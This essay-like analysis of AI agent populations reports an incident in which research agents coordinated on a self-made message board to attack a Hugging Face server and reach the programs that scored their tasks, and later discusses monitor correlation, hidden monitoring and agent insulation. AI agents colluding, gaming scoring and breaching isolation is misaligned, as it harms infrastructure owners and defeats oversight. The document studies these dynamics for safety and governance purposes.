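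In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report in the same month.

The agents had a lot in common before any of them read a message. About 95% of those involved ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many were also working on tasks that no model has ever solved. These account for 198 of the 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to take part.

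These common causes help explain why boards kept appearing. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the software store. By 8 July, agents in new runs were leaving messages again. The agent that founded the main board later that day had no information about the others, so it could not have copied a board.

But the earlier boards may also have contributed through training. OpenAI trained the research model while agents were using an improvised board, and found that training had reinforced the use of such channels. If so, something that agents once did together became part of the weights, and was then a common cause of the copies' behavior.

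### Before and after one post

Early on 11 July, one agent gained access to data on a Hugging Face server, and another reproduced the method and posted it to the board. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Newcomers don't account for the rise. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, although some may have joined only briefly.

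This is the best evidence in the record that the state of the board changed what agents did. The agents' weights and tasks were the same before and after the post, so these can't explain the timing by themselves. The weights also couldn't have contained a discovery that another agent made that morning. Agents were more likely to take part the longer they worked, but a gradual tendency is unlikely to produce such a sharp rise.

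The common causes still mattered. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about, or access to, the program that would score its task | 97 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

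The motives overlap, so the numbers add up to more than 100. They suggest that nearly all the agents had the same aim because of their shared situation, and that the post showed them a way to pursue it. This resembles the case of the hesitant copies, where a shared inclination and a visible signal had much more effect together than separately.

The labels are weak evidence, though. The investigators had no time to check them closely, and an agent's reasoning may not contain the real reason for its choice. The labelling agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues found that these labellers often took the point of view of the agents they studied.

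### An invention made twice, then copied

A small convention on the board shows a common cause and interaction producing the same behaviour. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox, a separate place where others could leave it messages, but no one used it. About five hours later, a second agent found the main list too crowded and made its own mailbox. It had apparently not seen the first, so similar agents with the same problem had come up with the same solution.

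After about eight more hours, another mailbox appeared. Seven minutes later, an agent inspected it, wrote in its reasoning that it would use "this new convention", and made one too. This is the earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found. Someone who only counted mailboxes would see a convention spreading steadily and miss the change from parallel invention to imitation.

A later practice also survived a change of members, at least in part. On 13 July, agents began to sign messages cryptographically to prove who had written them, and at least 19 agents were doing so by the end of the day. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and took up signing from the first set. This is similar to replacing the members of a naming game, but the investigators didn't study it further because it fell outside their agreed dates.

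### The comparison that is missing

OpenAI lists messages between agents as one of three factors behind the incident, alongside persistence and impossible tasks. The evidence above makes this plausible, but the transcripts cover only agents that used the board, out of tens of thousands in the same experiments. To measure the board's effect, we would need to know what similar agents did without it.

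A simple comparison with those other agents would be misleading, because the agents that found the board tended to have unsolved tasks and large reasoning allowances, which could have led them to look for shortcuts anyway. Matching agents by model, task and allowance would help, but hiding the board from randomly chosen agents would be better.

The incident also covers little more than one of the four conditions in the two-by-two test, the one in which copies of the same model can communicate. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in, but both models came from the same company and may have had similar training.

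OpenAI describes experiments, run after the incident, that changed a common cause instead of the board. When it tested agents on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This shows that what all the agents share can have a very large effect, but it doesn't show how much the board added.

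One event came close to an intervention on the group. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down. Activity on the board then fell sharply. But ordinary members stopped along with the coordinators, and the attack had produced little of use to the agents by then, so the drop doesn't show what the coordinators contributed.

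It is also unclear what on the board drew agents into the attack. They may have joined because a single post reported a working method, or because they saw hundreds of others joining. Researchers could test this in a sealed environment with a harmless group project. They would start copies of an agent from the same saved state and show each copy one of three boards. The first would be empty, the second would show a confirmed result but no participants, and the third would show many participants but no result.

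If the result alone were enough to make agents join, one agent's message would be the cause and the number of agents taking part would be incidental. If agents joined because many others had, regardless of which ones, that number would be a macro-level cause, like the number of rioters in Granovetter's riot example. OpenAI has deactivated the research model, so the test would have to use other models.

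### Agents on a social network

Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers far more data. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents, and compares their patterns of activity, popularity and discussion with those on human platforms. A close match between them wouldn't show that the agents influence one another as people do, because the agents could be reproducing patterns from the online discussions in their training text.

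*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds that the network resembles human ones in some ways, such as having short chains of contacts between members. But it concludes that the site may be "a social-media-shaped surface without sustained exchange", unless agents socialise very differently from us. Agents can be well connected without changing each other's behaviour.

Neighbours on a network may also act alike because similar agents tend to gather in the same places. According to the title of a paper cited in *Let There Be Claws* (2026), another study of Moltbook, this tendency and social contagion are "generically confounded" in observational studies. On Moltbook, agents could be similar because they share a model or because their owners gave them similar instructions.

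People are also a common cause, since an owner can tell an agent what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from emergent behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A wave of similar posts could therefore come from one person controlling many accounts.

The site's operators could test for influence directly by randomly choosing posts to hide from some agents, then comparing what those agents write next with what the other agents write. They would need to assign all of an owner's agents to the same group, because otherwise the owner could pass on what the hidden posts said.

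## At which level should these systems be explained and controlled?

Someone who wants to prevent sell-offs among AI traders could change the traders, hide the price or split the market into smaller ones. Each option suits a different explanation of why sell-offs happen. The explanations can all be true because they answer different questions, but they lead to different conclusions about who is responsible and where to intervene.

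### Three explanations of one sell-off

Suppose agents 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9 sell first in the ten-agent market, the display shows a 2.5% fall, and the other five agents then sell too.

At the level of the agents, agent 2 sold because it saw a fall of 2.5% and its rule is to sell after any fall of more than 2%. We can give a similar account of the other nine. From these accounts we can tell why a particular agent sold and whether it was working as its owner intended.

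The pattern-level explanation is that all ten agents sold because at least five sold first. This explains why the selling spread instead of stopping at five, and it implies that a different five would have had the same effect.

A structural explanation concerns who sees what and who is connected to whom. All ten agents watch one display that adds up everybody's sales. Suppose the exchange instead divided them into two groups of five and showed each group only the part of the fall that its own sales had caused. A group's display could then pass 2% only after all five members had sold, so nobody would be left to sell in response. The agents' rules and the number of first sellers are the same in both markets, so the difference in structure explains why one has a full sell-off and the other stops at five sales.

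### Who is responsible?

A natural test of responsibility is whether the harm would have happened anyway. With exactly five first sellers, any one of them could have prevented the sell-off by not selling. With six, none could have prevented it alone, because the other five would still have sold. By this test, five owners are responsible in the first case and nobody is in the second, although the second shock was larger.

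*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes two legal difficulties. The first is that it is often unclear who, if anyone, is liable for what a single agent does. Liability usually requires that somebody failed to take reasonable care, and there is little case law on what developers and users should expect from AI agents. The second is that even if every agent has a responsible owner, a court still has to divide the blame. The paper suggests that joint and several liability could help with the second difficulty, since it lets an injured party recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible. It would deal with the six sellers only if each owner had done something wrong, and selling an asset is not normally negligent.

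The other two explanations point to different people. If the sell-off happened because five sales had built up, we should look to the exchange, which could see the total and act on it. If it happened because ten agents with the same rule were watching one display, we should look to whoever designed the display and whoever admitted ten identical traders. Similarly, an agent-level account of the attack on Hugging Face leads to the agent that posted the method, which can't pay damages, while a structural account leads to the people who left a shared software store within reach of agents they meant to isolate.

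Even if a group passes the test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose and we treat it as one collective agent, predicting its behavior well doesn't settle who should compensate the victims.

### Comparing the levers

The table shows what would happen in the ten-agent market if five agents chosen at random sold first, under several possible changes:

| Change | Where it acts | Final fall |
|---|---|---|
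| None | | 5% |
| All ten agents wait for a fall of more than 3% | Agents | 2.5% |
| Eight of the ten wait for a fall of more than 3% | Agents | 5% in 22% of cases, otherwise 2.5% or 3% |
| The display keeps showing the price from before the five sales | Published aggregate | 2.5% while the freeze lasts |
| Two groups of five see separate displays | Structure | 2.5% |
| Five of the ten wait for a fall of more than 6% | Structure (diversity) | 2.5% to 5%, on average 3.75% |
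| The exchange allows one sale a minute | Structure (speed) | 5%, but more slowly |

Changing the agents works only if the change reaches nearly all of them. If two agents keep the old 2% rule and neither is among the first sellers, both sell at 2.5%. Their sales deepen the fall to 3.5%, and everyone else sells too. If only one agent keeps the old rule, its sale isn't enough to set off the others. By contrast, a small committed minority can sometimes overturn a naming convention. A company that runs all ten agents on one model can change them with one update, but ten separate owners would each have to agree, and an owner whose agent waits longer will lose more when the price is falling for a good reason. The new rule also only raises the tipping point, since seven first sellers would still set off the rest.

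The exchange has to freeze the display before the display shows the effect of the five sales. If it acted a moment later, the display would stay at 2.5% and the other five agents would sell. Even a well-timed freeze only postpones the problem unless something changes while it lasts, because the display will show 2.5% as soon as the exchange updates it. If somebody buys during the freeze and raises the price by 0.5%, the display will show 2.0% when it is updated, and nobody will sell.

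A frozen display also leaves the agents acting on a price that the exchange knows is wrong. Halting trading avoids this because the exchange can show the true price while nobody can act on it. As with the freeze, the five remaining agents will sell when trading resumes unless a buyer has arrived. Limiting the speed of trading also works by giving buyers time to respond.

Separate displays prevent the sell-off no matter how many agents sell first, and the exchange doesn't have to time anything or know the agents' rules. However, agents learn less about the market as a whole, and the separation would fail if they could see both displays or tell each other what they had seen.

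### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Stock exchanges have used trading halts for decades, so they offer the best real-world evidence on this kind of control. In the United States, a rule known as a circuit breaker stops all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close. The main worry about circuit breakers is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to trade before it starts and so trigger it.

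*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this could happen. During a halt, investors can't sell what they hold, even as news keeps arriving. Some therefore sell as the halt approaches, and the price has to drop further to attract buyers who will accept the risk of being stuck. The team then examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) reports that volatility rose at an accelerating rate as the market moved towards the threshold. Trading volume also rose.

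The model compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker, a comparison the data don't allow. A market close to the threshold has already fallen a long way, and large falls tend to bring heavy trading and volatile prices whether or not a halt is coming.

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, tried to solve this problem by comparing trading pauses with price moves from before the pause rule existed. After the flash crash of May 2010, US exchanges began to pause trading in any share for five minutes if its price moved too fast. They compared 195 of these pauses on NASDAQ with 1,755 earlier moves of more than 5% in five minutes, matched by share and direction. Volatility was higher than in the matched cases in the half hour before a pause, and about twice as high in the half hour after it.

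The pauses still did some good. They tended to break the price trend because traders placed more orders against it, and some started before the pause. Traders could also submit and cancel orders during the pause, and the price those orders implied settled soon after the pause began. Hautsch and Horvath infer that having a pause matters more than how long it lasts.

But their comparison cases may have been too mild. Under the original rule, a pause required a move of 10% within five minutes, twice the minimum for the matched cases. The rule that replaced it from 2013 required the price to be 5% away from its average over the last five minutes. A price that rises steadily by 5% in five minutes ends only about 2.5% above that average, so many of the matched moves might not have triggered a pause under either rule. Some of the extra volatility may therefore have come from larger shocks.

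In Europe, by contrast, Clapham (2018) found no magnet effect. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* studied 3,271 short interruptions on two trading venues and found that trading and volatility slowed down as prices approached the threshold, whether or not the threshold was public. A magnet effect should be stronger where the threshold is public, because traders can rush to beat a halt only if they know or can guess when it will start.

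The clearest failure was in China, which introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. The breaker, with a first threshold of 5%, stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts did not stabilise the market and delayed the response of prices to news. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studies a small group of shares that hit their daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the circuit breaker. Yet *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) finds that daily limits on individual shares calmed trading as prices approached them. Traders in the same country may therefore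 respond differently to different rules.

### Four halts in March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts appear to have calmed volatility without causing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges, the industry's self-regulator, and advisers from trading firms and banks.

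| Date | Halt began | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which the halt had begun. The report is about volatility, so this doesn't contradict it, but it shows that a 15-minute halt doesn't prevent prices from falling further.

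The evidence that the halts reduced volatility is weak. The group compared the four days that had halts with January 2020 and with other volatile days that spring, none of which had a halt. Volatility fell soon after trading resumed, but three of the halts began within six minutes of the market's opening. Share prices are usually most volatile in the morning, so some of the decline would probably have happened without the halts.

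According to Vereckey's article, Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it neared the threshold that month, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts. A 7% fall can happen because traders are correctly pricing in bad news, or because selling is triggering more selling. A rule based on the size of the fall halts trading in both cases, although a halt is more likely to help in the second. Chen suggests looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading and setting wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues on theoretical grounds that a halt triggered by high volatility would have a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a price level.

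### When agents adapt to the policy

The magnet effect is an example of a more general problem. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a regularity observed under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. In the post-war decades, for example, higher inflation often went with lower unemployment. But if a government tries to keep unemployment low by allowing permanent inflation, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in jobs disappears.

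The same thing can happen in the ten-agent market. Let $N$ be the number of first sellers, $T$ the total number of sales, and $\pi$ the exchange's policy. The macro regularity is

$$T = g_\pi(N),$$

where the subscript is a reminder that the function depends on the agents' rules, which may themselves depend on the policy. Under the original policy, $g(4) = 4$, because a fall of 2.0% sets off no further sales.

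Now suppose the exchange announces that it will halt trading once the price has fallen by 2.5%. To avoid being trapped, the agents decide to sell after a fall of more than 1.5%. When four agents sell first, the other six try to sell as well. One succeeds, the fall reaches 2.5%, and the halt traps the remaining five. The price falls further than it would have with no halt. The halt still helps when five agents sell first, because the fall stops at 2.5% instead of reaching 5%. But an exchange that relied on the old regularity would expect the halt to have no effect when only four sell first.

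The posted price is still a cause of the agents' behavior, but they now respond to it differently, so predictions based on their response under the old policy will be wrong.

The problem is likely to be worse with language-model agents, for two reasons. First, they can read the policy. A trader that learns only by trial and error needs to experience several halts before it changes its behaviour, but a language model can work out what a halt would mean from a single sentence in its prompt. Second, many copies of one model may reach the same conclusion at once, whereas people who read the policy will often reach different conclusions at different times.

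The other reason is that companies retrain or replace their models. New training can reinforce whatever behavior worked under the latest policy, much as OpenAI found that training had reinforced its agents' use of improvised message boards. Replacing a model for unrelated reasons can also break a regularity. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents play a cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. A policy tuned to one of these groups might fail after the operator switched models.

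Dyer and colleagues partly answer Lucas's objection by training a surrogate model on interventions such as lockdowns. But the simulated people in their epidemic followed fixed rules, and none of them brought a trip forward on hearing that a lockdown was coming. If real people do this, the surrogate can match the simulator perfectly and still mispredict the policy's effects. It is also not guaranteed to be accurate for policies outside the set it was trained to handle.

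Lucas's remedy was to base predictions on things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. For a deployed language model, the nearest equivalent is its weights, which stay fixed until the next update. A company can therefore put a proposed policy into its agents' prompts, run the agents in a simulation, and train the surrogate on the results. This captures how the agents react to reading the policy, but the company would need to repeat the process after every update and still wouldn't know how other companies' agents would adapt.

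### Proposals for populations of AI agents

Most proposals for governing groups of AI agents combine several levers. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, start from the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents that pass work to one another, with no single agent having all the abilities. They would place such agents in a controlled market and regulate how they interact. The table lists some of their proposals and some from Hammond and colleagues:

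| Proposal | Made by | Where it acts | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or slow agents if activity passes a threshold | Hammond and colleagues; Tomašev and colleagues | Structure (speed) | Trading halts, with mixed results |
| Stagger model updates | Hammond and colleagues | Structure | Simulations in which timing changed the outcome |
| Limit the number of agents that interact | Hammond and colleagues | Structure | Pricing simulations, which partly count against it |
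| Charge agents a small tax on each interaction | Tomašev and colleagues | Agents' incentives | An analogy with taxes on financial trades |
| Insulate agents from the internet and from each other | Tomašev and colleagues | Structure | The Hugging Face attack, where isolation failed |
| Give every agent an identity | Both | Agents | An analogy with reputation in online marketplaces |

None of this work includes a test on a large population of AI agents. Hammond and colleagues say research on unstable group dynamics has mostly used small, abstract games with simple learning programs. Tomašev and colleagues say researchers still need to build and evaluate prototypes of their proposed markets, starting with narrow uses.

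Their circuit breaker could respond to a surge in transactions, to one group taking an unusual share of resources, or to agents creating new tools unusually fast. Responses would range from higher fees and slower access for a few agents to a pause in all non-essential activity. Starting with small, local measures seems wise, since an agent has less reason to rush if it will only lose a little speed. Activity would resume once the system had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The ten-agent market shows why containment matters. If the agents and what they see haven't changed during the pause, classifying the problem won't stop the cascade.

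Tomašev and colleagues would also hide the details of monitoring from the agents, so that the agents can't plan around it. This should make it harder for agents to adapt by reading about the monitoring, but they could still learn the limits by reaching them, and agents with internet access could read any rule a regulator published.

Staggered updates would stop every agent from changing at the same moment. They could also give an early warning of a bad update, but only if the trial includes enough agents. Suppose all ten traders start with a 3% threshold and a faulty update lowers it to 2%. If one agent has been updated, five initial sellers can never trigger a full sell-off. They trigger one in 22% of cases if two agents have been updated, and in 50% if three have. A company that tried the update on a single agent would therefore see nothing wrong, however carefully it observed that agent.

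A limit on the number of agents could prevent congestion but make collusion easier. In the pricing simulations, the largest groups were the least successful at colluding, whether the sellers used Q-learning or language models. A regulator would need to know which danger it was trying to prevent before choosing a limit.

Taxes work only on agents that take costs into account. A small tax on sales would have no effect on the ten-agent market, because its agents' rule uses only the price. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a more targeted charge for adding information to a shared database. The charge would be high if 95% of an entry repeated existing material and low if the entry was new and verifiable. An agent trained to save money might respond by rewording old material until it looked new, which is another form of the adaptation Lucas described.

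Insulation is the most direct structural proposal. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, classifies agent markets by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how easily activity crosses their boundaries. It suggests that higher-risk sectors might have to test agents in a sealed market first. A fully sealed market is safer but has little economic value, so Tomašev and colleagues favour one with a few monitored openings. They argue that regulating visible interactions between agents may be easier than aligning the hidden reasoning of one powerful system. But in the Hugging Face case, the important interactions went through a channel that nobody had designed for communication, so only someone who knew where to look could see them.

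Registering each agent's legal owner and recording its actions would make agent-level explanations much easier to establish. It wouldn't resolve the case of the six sellers, because a complete record would still show that no single sale was necessary. For correlated behaviour, Hammond and colleagues point to a structural record, the "ecosystem graph", which documents which AI products depend on which models and data. With such a graph, a regulator could learn that ten apparently independent traders run on one model before they all sell together.

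Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any single measure to be enough. They propose several layers of defence, and say these would be robust if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. But if both layers are AI monitors running on the same model, their misses could be as strongly correlated as the forecasting errors in the study of prediction markets, where the average correlation was 0.68. The share that gets past both would then be

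$$0.1^2 + 0.68 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \approx 7.1\%.$$

The second layer would stop less than a third of what the first one missed, instead of nine-tenths. Using a different model for each layer should help, but separately trained models also share some mistakes, so at least one layer should probably not depend on a language model.
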